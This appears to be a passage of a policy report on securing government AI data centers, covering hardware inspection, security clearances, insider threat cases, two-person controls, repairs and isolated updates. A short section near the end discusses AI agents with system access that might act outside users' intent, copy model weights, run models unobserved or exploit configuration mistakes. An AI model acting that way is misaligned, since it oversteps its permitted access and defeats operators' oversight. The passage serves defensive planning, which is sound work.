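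A component inventory is most useful after someone discovers a problem, because the site can use it to find every affected part quickly. On its own, it would not reveal the radios in the inverters, which were missing from the documents. To find parts like these, inspectors have to open the equipment and compare it with the list. Attackers can also hide tampering by repacking equipment after they alter it, as NSA's staff did. An agency should therefore use seals that are hard to copy, photograph them before the shipment leaves and send the pictures separately.

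Designing a site to tolerate malicious parts helps protect it even when nobody finds them. If accelerators or network cards encrypt traffic before it enters a fiber, a malicious optical module receives only encrypted data. Safety devices that software cannot override also protect the hall from a tampered pump controller. But a Trojan in an accelerator has access to unencrypted weights and can corrupt results or stop the chip, so the site still needs spare equipment and regular comparisons between different machines.

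The Navy's assistant runs on few enough servers that inspectors could check each one thoroughly. If it had 600 servers and each took an hour to inspect, one team could finish in about 15 weeks. The Navy could also choose the racks at random from its cloud provider's commercial stock.

The intelligence agency's training cluster might have 25,000 servers, and inspecting them all would take 12 teams a year. The agency should inspect every machine that stores keys or controls the outbound cap, and a sample of the rest. Some altered parts may still get through, so it could spend most of its remaining effort on encrypted links and on checking results. It also has the stronger case for asking a chipmaker to avoid lookalike cells, because an order this large gives it some influence over a future generation of chips.

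## Vetting staff and contractors

A foreign intelligence service that cannot get an altered server past inspectors can still try to recruit the technician who installs it. Vetting is meant to keep out people who already work for an adversary or whom an adversary could easily bribe or blackmail. The US government requires anyone who handles classified information to go through its clearance process, while the SL5 draft's scheme for private labs is voluntary.

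### Who needs which clearance

Some people with access to a data center never enter it. The last column is a plausible plan for the intelligence agency's Top Secret training site, not an official rule.

| Group | What a disloyal member could do | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Let someone in or ignore an alarm | Top Secret inside, lower at the outer gate |
| Hardware technicians | Remove a disk or fit a tap | Top Secret |
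| Power and cooling staff | Stop the cluster | Top Secret inside, background check elsewhere |
| Vendor engineers | Install malicious firmware | Top Secret, or a technically qualified escort |
| Cloud administrators | Reach every server and change access rights | Top Secret |
| AI researchers | Sabotage the model or pass on training methods | Top Secret |
| Remote support staff | Suggest harmful commands for others to run | No connection; written advice only |

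Agencies set the clearance for a position by judging how much damage someone in that job could do. People who need Secret information for their job must undergo a moderate-risk investigation, and those who need Top Secret information must undergo a high-risk one. Even people with the right clearance are allowed to see only what they need for their work.

A contractor can request a clearance only for employees who need classified information. This limits the number of clearances, but it leaves a gap in a data center, where a cooling technician who doesn't need classified information could still shut down the cluster. INSA (2026), an association of intelligence agencies' contractors and partners, describes a similar gap inside companies, where IT and administrative staff have privileged access to corporate networks without the vetting that their cleared colleagues go through. An agency can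 narrow the gap by requiring background checks for these workers in its contracts.

### From the questionnaire to the decision

An employer has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Lying on it is a federal crime. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most investigations, compares the answers with criminal, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them.

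An adjudicator then weighs the results under 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. A problem under one guideline does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent it was and whether the applicant was honest about it, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. AI researchers are most likely to be asked about relatives abroad, consulting work for foreign companies, and past hacking.

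While the investigation continues, the government can grant interim access after a few quick checks. Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA and NSA, also require a polygraph. A counterintelligence polygraph covers spying, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, and a full-scope polygraph adds questions about crime and drugs. Most jobs that need only a Secret clearance, such as those at the Navy's site, do not require a polygraph.

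### Waiting times and backlogs

For defense contractors, the clearance decision now takes longer than the investigation, according to the latest figures from a DCSA presentation reported by ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances.

| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
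| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave processing times of 227 days for Top Secret clearances and 156 for Secret. Those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA now averages all cases, so comparing its new figures with the March ones does not show how much the process has slowed.

Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows high-risk investigations falling from 157 to 60 days and moderate-risk ones from 68 to 40, again for the fastest 90%. But the council's averages for the full process combine contractors with civilian staff and a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), so a data center that will rely on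 contractors should plan with the contractor figures.

The backlog has started growing again. DCSA's pending investigations fell 56% during 2025, to about 117,000, and reached a low of 98,000 in January 2026. By the third quarter of the fiscal year, the council counted more than 152,000. Part of the increase came from automated alerts about people who already have clearances. The number of alerts that needed an investigator tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose from fiscal 2022 to 2025. It also found that the new computer system for vetting, due for completion in fiscal 2027, lacks a reliable schedule.

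Suppose the intelligence agency's training site needs 400 people with Top Secret clearances and 15% of them leave each year. The agency has to replace 60 people a year, and if each clearance takes 243 days, about 40 replacements will be waiting for clearance at any time. The agency should start hiring replacements at least eight months before it needs them.

Interim access shortens the wait. The council estimates that about 80% of workers start before their final determination, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes jobs without classified access. At an AI site, new staff could begin by working on unclassified code. They should not handle encryption keys or the outbound cap until investigators have finished, because interim decisions come before the interviews most likely to reveal information missing from databases.

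### Company clearances and foreign owners

A company needs a facility clearance, which covers the company as well as its premises, before it can receive classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the company's key managers need personal clearances.

DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to report, among other things, foreign holdings of 5% or more, foreign citizens on its board, foreign debts and large foreign revenues. The remedy depends on how much control the foreign owner has. For a small stake without a board seat, a board resolution that bars the investor from classified work may be enough. A foreign majority owner may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens, who then run the company without its involvement.

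These rules matter for AI because several leading labs have taken money from Gulf state investment funds. Such passive stakes do not necessarily prevent a lab from getting a facility clearance. However, the ownership review is better at finding a foreign shareholder than a foreign engineer on a subcontractor's staff. A lab that trains a model on unclassified data may not need a facility clearance, but Section 847 of the 2020 defense authorization act calls for ownership reviews for many unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million, which could cover some of these labs.

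### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which is unclassified but includes material that directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that hiring Americans to maintain the cloud would have made it too expensive for the government. Microsoft instead hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers online.

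An engineer in China would take on a support request and meet online with an escort in the United States, who would copy the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. At one contractor, a team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. The contractor advertised the job at pay starting at $18 an hour. It required a Secret clearance but treated technical skills as a bonus.

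Many escorts therefore could not tell whether the commands were safe. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". An escort who still had the job said a malicious change would get caught, but perhaps only after it had done damage.

Microsoft replied that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it trained the escorts and reviewed requests. A former vice president said audit logs and other controls made the remaining risk minimal. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used the arrangement to attack the government. But the engineers learned details of how the cloud worked, and Chinese law makes it hard for citizens to refuse a request from the security services.

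The arrangement lasted despite several warnings. People involved in the work, including a Microsoft cybersecurity leader, told the company it was risky. In 2024 a former contractor complained to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general of the department's IT agency looked into the complaint, closed the case and referred it to management. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, but ProPublica later obtained one of the company's security plans and found no mention of China or foreign engineers.

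Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds that July. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered an investigation and an outside audit. In September the department changed its security requirements for cloud providers to allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries" and to require that escorts be technically qualified in the system they supervise. Logs must record the escort, the worker being escorted, the country of origin and every command.

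Congress enacted a ban in December, in section 1692 of the 2026 defense authorization act. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes it as covering citizens of countries such as China and Russia, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) and ProPublica describe it as covering people located there. The confusion may come from an earlier House proposal by Representative Elise Stefanik, which used citizenship. Location seems to be the better reading, since the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), which the act required, also concerns contractors "located in" countries of concern. Contractors should check the act itself, because a ban based on citizenship would cover a Chinese citizen working in Virginia and a ban based on location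 would not.

The law also required a briefing to Congress by June 1, 2026, then one each year for three years. Its ban covers only Defense Department clouds. Microsoft has confirmed using a similar arrangement in a cloud for other federal agencies.

Classified clouds already require cleared Americans, so this exact arrangement should not occur at either of the hypothetical sites, but the skill gap still could. For example, a guard escorting an uncleared vendor engineer who has come to repair an accelerator can stop the engineer from taking a disk but cannot tell whether a firmware update is safe.

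### What spy cases show about vetting

*Changes in Espionage by Americans*, Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2007. Among those who began after 1990, about two-thirds volunteered, and 37% had no security clearance. Vetting therefore failed to stop the majority, who held clearances, and the rest found something to pass on without one.

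Many spies began spying only after they were hired, so investigators could not have found evidence of it when they first applied. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he offered secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was in debt after a divorce. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets in 1979. Ana Montes, however, had already been recruited by Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and the agency's screening missed it.

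The government has since replaced periodic reinvestigations of clearance holders with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks. These checks could flag debts like Ames's, but not a private change of loyalty.

These cases cannot show what share of spies vetting stops, because they include only people who got caught. Nobody knows how many agents failed the investigation or never applied because of it. Vetting probably makes it harder for a state to place its own officer in a job under a false history, which takes years to prepare. It offers much less protection against an employee who becomes angry or short of money five years later.

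### Why the polygraph flags so many innocent people

The National Research Council's 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, explains why it is hard to find a rare spy by testing everyone. Its example has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with fairly high accuracy. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be for someone to fail.

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
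|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare the innocent | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The test wrongly flags 16% of innocent people, so at a training site with 400 staff and one spy, about 64 loyal employees would fail. With the second setting, eight of the ten spies keep their jobs. The council assumed an accuracy it considered optimistic for screening, so real results would probably be worse.

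Supporters of the polygraph point out that it deters some people and gets others to admit things they left off the questionnaire. The council accepted that this can happen but concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on in employee screening. Ames passed two polygraphs while spying. An agency that uses the test should treat a failure as a reason to investigate further and should not relax its other controls for people who pass.

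The same arithmetic applies to any tool that screens a large group for a few spies, including software that looks for suspicious patterns in questionnaires.

### Private sensitivity levels

AI labs cannot give their staff government clearances, so Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels. Everyone at a lab gets at least level 1, which involves a basic check and a confidentiality agreement. Staff at level 3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at level 4 must report travel as well. Level 5 is for custodians of the model weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only they may enter a red zone without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

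| | Government Top Secret | SL5 draft, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | SF-86 | "Private SF-86" |
| Records | Can include law enforcement and intelligence files | Only what a company may lawfully obtain |
| Penalty for lying | Prosecution | Usually dismissal |
| Later checks | Continuous vetting | New screening every 13 months, plus monitoring |
| Non-citizens | Not eligible | Undecided |

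A company might check its staff more often than the government does, but it cannot ask an intelligence service whether an applicant's friend is a foreign spy. The SL5 draft therefore calls private vetting "inherently limited". It also questions how much monitoring is legal under the laws of states such as California, where several leading labs are based.

The task force seems to have moved further toward government vetting since then. Its web page *Personnel Screening*, apparently a newer version of the draft's rule, lets labs either use the five levels or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates their staff. The task force says the partnership gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal authority.

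Private questionnaires would also give attackers a new target. About a decade ago, hackers whom investigators linked to China stole the US government's personal information on more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for clearances. A lab that collected similar files would have to guard its records of employees' debts, relatives and past mistakes almost as carefully as the model weights.

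For a government site, the private vetting levels matter mainly at the supplier. The Navy needs cleared staff in any case, but its contract could require the lab to vet its staff to one of those levels to protect the lab's copy of the weights.

### Foreign-born AI specialists

Only US citizens can get a security clearance, but citizens born abroad are eligible for every level. In rare cases, a non-citizen with special skills can receive a limited authorization that covers information up to Secret but excludes intelligence. The training site therefore has to exclude non-citizens from its Top Secret work. Its managers still have to decide how to treat naturalized citizens and people with family abroad, and whether non-citizens can help from outside.

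The strongest security argument for caution is that an adversary can threaten workers' relatives who live under its control. Cases in the AI industry also support caution. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers.

Herbig found that spies who began after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalized citizens or to have foreign ties, though 65% of the later group were native-born. Naturalized citizens probably made up less than 35% of people with access to secrets, so their rate of spying may have been above average. But Herbig recorded only a few dozen spies in those years, out of millions of people with clearances, so foreign birth, like a failed polygraph, is very weak evidence that a particular person is a spy.

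Excluding everyone born abroad would also rule out much of the available talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees may since have become US citizens. The Manhattan Project depended on European scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

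Suspecting people because of their national origin can also harm the innocent. In 2021, under the China Initiative, the Justice Department charged MIT professor Gang Chen, a naturalized citizen, with concealing ties to China. It dropped the case a year later and ended the program soon afterward. Researchers who expect such treatment may avoid government work.

It would be fairer and probably more effective to examine each person's actual ties, as the guideline on foreign influence already requires, and to scrutinize a native-born engineer with a foreign business partner just as closely. Non-citizens could still write and test training software on public data outside the classified site, but cleared engineers would have to review the code before signing it.

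### Clearing more people or needing fewer

The engineers who trained a model know best how to repair it, which is a good reason to clear some of the lab's staff. But Top Secret clearances take about eight months, and the lab's non-citizens are not eligible. An agency could also lose access to cleared engineers because of a dispute between the lab and the government that has nothing to do with the engineers' loyalty. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (May 2026) reported on one such dispute, a court fight that followed Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for its models.

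The government could instead lend the lab its own cleared staff to help protect the original weights. This would avoid the wait for new clearances, but few officials have experience with frontier models. If a borrowed official can't understand what the lab's engineers are doing, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the digital escorts. Nevo makes personnel security one of five parts of a proposed national program to reach SL5. ClearanceJobs reports that an intelligence authorization bill calls for an AI security playbook covering insider threats and clearances. Either the program or the playbook could become a way to share government vetting with labs.

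Reducing the number of people with access may help more than improving the vetting. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of working for an adversary. With 400 people, the chance of at least one spy is 33%. Vetting that halves each person's risk lowers this to 18%, but a design that needs only 40 people lowers it to 4%. However, a foreign service would concentrate on the 40 people who remain. Those 40 would also need backups for illness and holidays, and each might have more power than before.

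RAND's sealed inference center would suit this approach because its software is fixed. The Navy could run its site with a small cleared team that includes at least one accelerator specialist on every shift. When the team needs help from a vendor, it could describe the fault without including classified data, and the specialist could test the vendor's suggested commands on a spare server first.

Training needs more people, but most of the intelligence agency's researchers could work outside the enclave that holds the model weights. The agency could then reserve its most experienced investigators for vetting administrators, people who sign code, and technicians who open servers.

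## Monitoring insiders and controlling maintenance

A clearance can't guarantee that the 400 people at the intelligence agency's training site will stay loyal for as long as they work there. Technicians have to open the servers to repair them, so the site can't keep people away from the machines.

Executive Order 13587 has required agencies with classified networks to run insider threat programs since 2011. A separate directive, CNSSD 504, requires them to monitor what users do on national security systems and to be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and keep copies of the files people move. Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar but voluntary program for private labs.

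### What each control can catch

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Cost in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vetting | Arrests, debts, suspicious payments | A private change of loyalty | Investigators to follow up alerts |
| Activity monitoring | Bulk copying, searches unrelated to the job | Handwritten notes, memorized ideas | Analysts to check false alarms |
| Compartments | Attempts to open files outside one's own area | Theft within the area, administrators who can cross the boundaries | Slower research |
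| Two-person integrity | Someone acting alone | Two people working together | Up to twice the labor |
| Dual authorization | One person moving the weights | A request that hides its real purpose | Delays when approvers are away |
| Travel and contact reports | Ties that a person admits or hides badly | Careful liars | Forms and people to review them |

Continuous vetting checks clearance holders against records of crime, terrorism, credit, suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, and against other public records. The government now learns of an arrest or a bankruptcy much sooner than when it repeated investigations only about every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. But an alert shows only that a record exists, so someone still has to find out whether a large payment, for example, was a bribe or an inheritance.

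Clearance holders must also get approval for private foreign travel and report close or continuing contacts with foreigners. The government can compare their travel reports with border records, which a private lab cannot do. A spy is unlikely to report a meeting with a handler, but the rule gives investigators a reason to act when they discover an unreported trip, even if they can't prove what happened on it.

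### Four insiders who got past the controls

Edward Snowden was a contractor with administrator access at an NSA site in Hawaii when he copied a large number of secret documents in 2013. Administrators can often open files their work doesn't require, so the access limits on other staff did little to restrict him. Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site. After the leak, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to replace about 90% of them with automation.

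In November 2024, a judge sentenced Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, to 15 years in prison for posting classified documents in an online chat group. In fall 2022, supervisors had told him to stop taking notes on intelligence and researching subjects unrelated to his job, but a colleague saw him doing it again early the next year. The Air Force's inspector general later found that three people in his chain of command had known of such incidents, and that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leaks by months. The night crew had only three people, and maintenance checks could leave each of them alone for hours in a facility where secret material was not locked away.

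Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist who joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2019, held a Top Secret clearance and worked with its Insider Threat Division, according to *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia. He had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government, and the FBI began its operation in March 2025 after a tip. Agents posing as that government's officials arranged a dead drop, a hiding place where he could leave material for them. He copied the information by hand onto a notepad and carried the notes out of the building. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* that he was apparently unhappy with the Trump administration. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces up to life in prison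 at his sentencing in January 2027, according to Belmore (2026) in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*.

A hostile intelligence service would have kept Laatsch's offer secret, and no tip would have reached the FBI. His case is therefore weak evidence of whether his own agency's monitoring would have caught him in time.

While working at Google, Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that, while still at Google, he secretly negotiated to become technology chief at one Chinese company and founded another. According to prosecutors, he copied the material into a note-taking app before uploading it, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office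 so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. Google discovered the full extent of the uploads only around the time he resigned, in December 2023.

In August 2026, a judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld his conviction for trade secret theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and reports that the evidence did not prove he intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the judge's description is right, a disorganized thief took material from a leading AI company for almost a year before anyone stopped him, and a professional would probably have been more successful.

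### Secrets that people can carry in their heads

An air gap would have blocked Ding's uploads but not Laatsch's handwritten notes, and some AI secrets are short enough to memorize. RAND's study of algorithmic insights explains why they are worth stealing. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Unlike a stolen model, which is one finished product, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Using it takes computers, data and engineers, all of which a major power has.

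RAND asked 20 experts to judge how feasible various attacks were. Those at its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, such as recruiting employees or drawing information out of them in conversation, as the most important threat. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. These are the opinions of a small group. RAND considered only theft, so the measures it recommends may not stop sabotage, and they are advice for companies that does not bind government sites.

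The main defense RAND recommends is dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people know the whole method. The table shows some of the measures RAND adds at each level, using the same scale of attackers as its study of model weights.

| Level | Compartments | Rules for people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures |
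| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of who may enter | Behavior monitoring, spot checks |
| 4 | Encryption and the operating system separate the compartments | Relationship reports, travel limits, mandatory vacations, searches on leaving |
| 5 | Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments | Clearances or equivalent, no remote work, on-site housing |

Mandatory vacations and job rotation help because a replacement may notice something the usual operator has been hiding. They are easy to adopt if the site already has enough trained staff. Level 5's ban on working in two top compartments is much more disruptive, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strict measures would improve security and be expensive, but they disagreed about when the benefit justified the expense.

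An intelligence agency already clears its staff and forbids them to take classified work home, so it would give up less than a private lab by adopting strict insider controls. Housing staff on site would be a drastic step even for an agency, and it may not stop spies. The Manhattan Project housed its scientists at Los Alamos and censored their mail, but Fuchs and Hall still spied on it. Dividing the work into compartments can make slow sabotage harder to notice because fewer people understand the whole training process. The agency could let a small group of reviewers see across the compartments, but it would then have to watch them especially closely.

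### Two people for every critical action

The US government has long used two-person integrity to protect nuclear weapons and Top Secret encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues would require it throughout the red zone at all times, and would have the site log everything escorted people do there.

Thiergart and colleagues also want two people, at least one of them a weight custodian, to approve operations on the weights or their keys. The site can enforce this dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic key among several custodians so that no single person can use it.

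Such a rule can stop work if custodians are hard to reach. Suppose each custodian is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the site has only two custodians and needs both, it can act 81% of the time. If it has five and any two will do, the figure rises to 99.95%, but a foreign intelligence service then has more pairs it could recruit. A military command that may need to move a model during an attack should probably accept that risk, and practice reaching its custodians at night.

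Approvers also have to know what they are approving. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The hackers changed what the signers saw on their screens, so the signers approved a transaction they didn't intend. For each request, an AI site should use a separate, simple device to show approvers which file will move, how large it is and where it will go.

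### Repairs at a site with 50,000 accelerators

Guo and Tomlinson describe daily and sometimes hourly hardware failures but give no exact rate. The most detailed public count for a single training run is still Meta's from 2024. While training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 is less precise, mentioning only that hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour on multiple groups of 8,960 chips. Nobody seems to have published a full count for a 2026 cluster.

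At Meta's rate, a site with 50,000 accelerators would have about 24 interruptions a day, 18 or 19 of them from hardware. Some of those need only a restart, but a broken fan or spare power supply needs replacing even though it interrupts nothing. So 18 repairs a day is a reasonable guess, though the real number could easily be half or double that. Another Meta study found 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days on one research cluster and 6.5 on another, which would mean about 15 and 41 failures a day at this site if each server held eight accelerators.

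The next table assumes that a repair takes two people two hours, including paperwork and a test afterward. Each technician spends six hours of a shift in the hall and works 220 days a year.

| Repairs per day | Hours of work per day | Technicians on duty | Technicians employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 7 | 11 |
| 18 | 72 | 12 | 20 |
| 40 | 160 | 27 | 44 |

In the middle case, the site makes about 6,600 two-person repairs a year, and requiring the second person adds ten technicians to the payroll. Their pay is small compared with the $1.5 billion cost of the site's accelerators, at $30,000 each. Finding ten more people with Top Secret clearances and the right skills could be harder than paying them. The intelligence agency's cluster of 25,000 servers would be four times as large as this one and need about 80 technicians, a fifth of its staff.

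The rule is relatively more expensive at a small site. The Navy's 600 servers would need only about two repairs a day, which is work for roughly two employees, but keeping a pair on duty around the clock takes about ten.

Either site can save labor by making repairs only during the day. Guo and Tomlinson describe software that lets a training run continue after a machine fails by having the remaining machines redo the lost work. If the 50,000-accelerator site left its broken servers alone from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 45 would be out of service by then, less than 1% of the cluster. Nobody would have to open a server at night, and the site would avoid the situation at Teixeira's base, where a few people worked for hours without supervision.

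Managers should choose the pairs at random each day, but this does not fully prevent collusion. If two of the 20 technicians work for an adversary and the site forms six pairs a day, the two will be paired about once a month, though they can't choose the day or the server. Before the server rejoins the cluster, a different pair should therefore inspect it, compare photographs of the board and check that the server attests correctly.

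The second person also has to understand the repair. Microsoft's digital escorts often could not judge the commands they copied, and a guard watching a technician replace a memory module has much the same problem. Vendor engineers are a particular concern because they may know the machine better than anyone else in the room. The site should use them only for faults its own staff can't fix, and have its best specialist watch them.

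### Spare parts, returns and destruction

Technicians should take spares only from a locked store of parts that inspectors checked on arrival. At 18 repairs a day, a month's supply is roughly 540 parts. Someone other than the technicians should add each new machine to the list of hardware that may receive the decryption key. Otherwise a technician could replace a good server with a tampered one and also approve it.

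Manufacturers normally want failed parts back before they honor a warranty, but a broken disk may still hold readable data, and a network card or accelerator has permanent memory for its firmware. The fast memory beside an accelerator loses its contents when the power goes off, though researchers showed in 2008 that ordinary memory chips can keep data for minutes if cooled first. A site should therefore leave failed parts unpowered for a while before removing them from the hall.

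Keeping every failed accelerator would be expensive. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory. If every such fault meant a dead chip, a site with 50,000 accelerators would lose about 4,500 a year, worth $135 million at $30,000 each. The true number is probably far lower because many faults disappear after a reset, but the cost would still push sites to return failed parts. Before buying, the agency should get the manufacturer to agree to accept a photograph and a certificate of destruction instead of the chip. Some server makers already sell a similar option for disks.

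NSA sets the standards for destroying storage devices that hold classified data. Solid-state drives must be ground into particles no larger than two millimeters. Encryption also helps protect the data if a drive disappears on the way to destruction, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Two people should watch the destruction and compare each serial number with the inventory.

These controls can fail if records are poor. Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to dispose of old equipment. The company had no experience in destroying data, and some of the devices were later offered for sale online with customers' information still on them. In a separate program to replace equipment, the bank could not account for 42 servers. It paid a $35 million penalty in 2022.

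### Updating an isolated network

Software maintenance gives attackers another route into the site. In 2008 an infected USB drive at a base in the Middle East spread malicious software to classified US military networks, and the Pentagon took about 14 months to clean them. An isolated site still needs updates, so it should bring them in through one guarded channel and ban all other removable media.

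In a careful process, staff download the update on a separate machine outside the cluster, check its signature and scan it. They then send it through a data diode that only lets data in, or carry it in on a disk that never leaves again. Inside, engineers install it on a few spare servers and watch how they behave. Two people approve the wider installation, which proceeds in stages so that a faulty update can't stop the whole cluster at once.

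Each step adds delay, while attackers need less and less time to exploit a published flaw. Isolation gives the site some extra time, since an outsider can't reach most of its software directly. Engineers should first fix flaws that a malicious document or an insider could exploit, and those in the equipment that enforces the isolation, such as the diodes' controllers.

Waiting a few weeks to install an update can also help, because other customers may discover a bad update first. A wait that short would not have helped against the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers inserted malicious code into genuine, signed updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the attack did not become public for about nine months. A sealed site that installed the same update would have been infected too, although the malicious code could not have contacted its makers over the internet.

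### AI agents with system access

Operators may want AI agents to read error logs, diagnose faults and install updates, which would reduce the number of people with access but create another kind of insider. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), voluntary guidance issued in October, covers agents that act outside their users' intent and treats cases where an attacker tricks the agent as a different kind of incident. It advises operators to give agents only the access a task needs, limit communication between agents, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Operators should look especially for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved, and should be able to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. Continuous vetting and travel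 reports are useless for agents, but dual authorization still works if a person gives the second approval. Two copies of the same model should not approve each other's commands, because they may share a flaw.

### Privacy, morale and false alarms

Even accurate monitoring software produces many false alarms. If 400 people each work 220 days a year and the software wrongly flags 1% of those days, analysts get 880 false alarms a year. At four hours each, checking them would keep two analysts busy full time. Making the software less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of days, cuts the number to 88, but the software is then more likely to miss a thief who copies a little each day.

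Government sites have a fairly clear legal basis for close monitoring. To get access to Defense Department systems, users must accept a notice that the government may monitor them. Some limits still apply, for example on reading an employee's messages to a lawyer. Private labs face more uncertainty, in California and elsewhere. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, which a lab might want to use at its doors.

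Close monitoring may also make some people behave worse. In an experiment with about 200 American employees, published in 2022, those told they were under surveillance cheated more than the others. They felt less responsible for their own conduct, though fair treatment reduced the effect. The participants were ordinary workers doing a minor task, so the result may not apply to cleared staff who expect surveillance. It still suggests that an agency should explain what it monitors and give people a way to challenge mistakes.

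Political opinions are a poor reason to investigate someone. Laatsch apparently disliked the administration, but so did many loyal federal employees. Treating such views as a warning sign would create many false alarms and might drive good staff away. An independent office where people can report wrongdoing without losing their jobs would be more useful, and RAND recommends one even at its second security level. It would not stop a determined leaker, but it might help some people with a grievance before they contact a journalist or a foreign government.

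The most intrusive monitoring makes sense for administrators, weight custodians and technicians, who can do the most damage alone. Researchers outside the weight enclave could work under lighter rules. The site also needs all of these staff to report worrying behavior by colleagues. According to the inspector general, some of Teixeira's supervisors held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact. People may be more willing to report a colleague if the usual first response is a quiet conversation and a temporary limit on access.

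## Testing and accrediting the site

The official who accepts a site's remaining risk needs evidence that its defenses work, but a foreign service with secret methods will look for an attack that the evidence doesn't cover.

| Evidence | What it can show | What a capable state could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Control checklist | Required measures exist | Measures that don't work, routes the list leaves out |
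| Penetration test | Weaknesses that skilled outsiders find in a few weeks | Unknown flaws, patience |
| Exfiltration test | How much data gets out by the routes testers tried | Routes they didn't think of |
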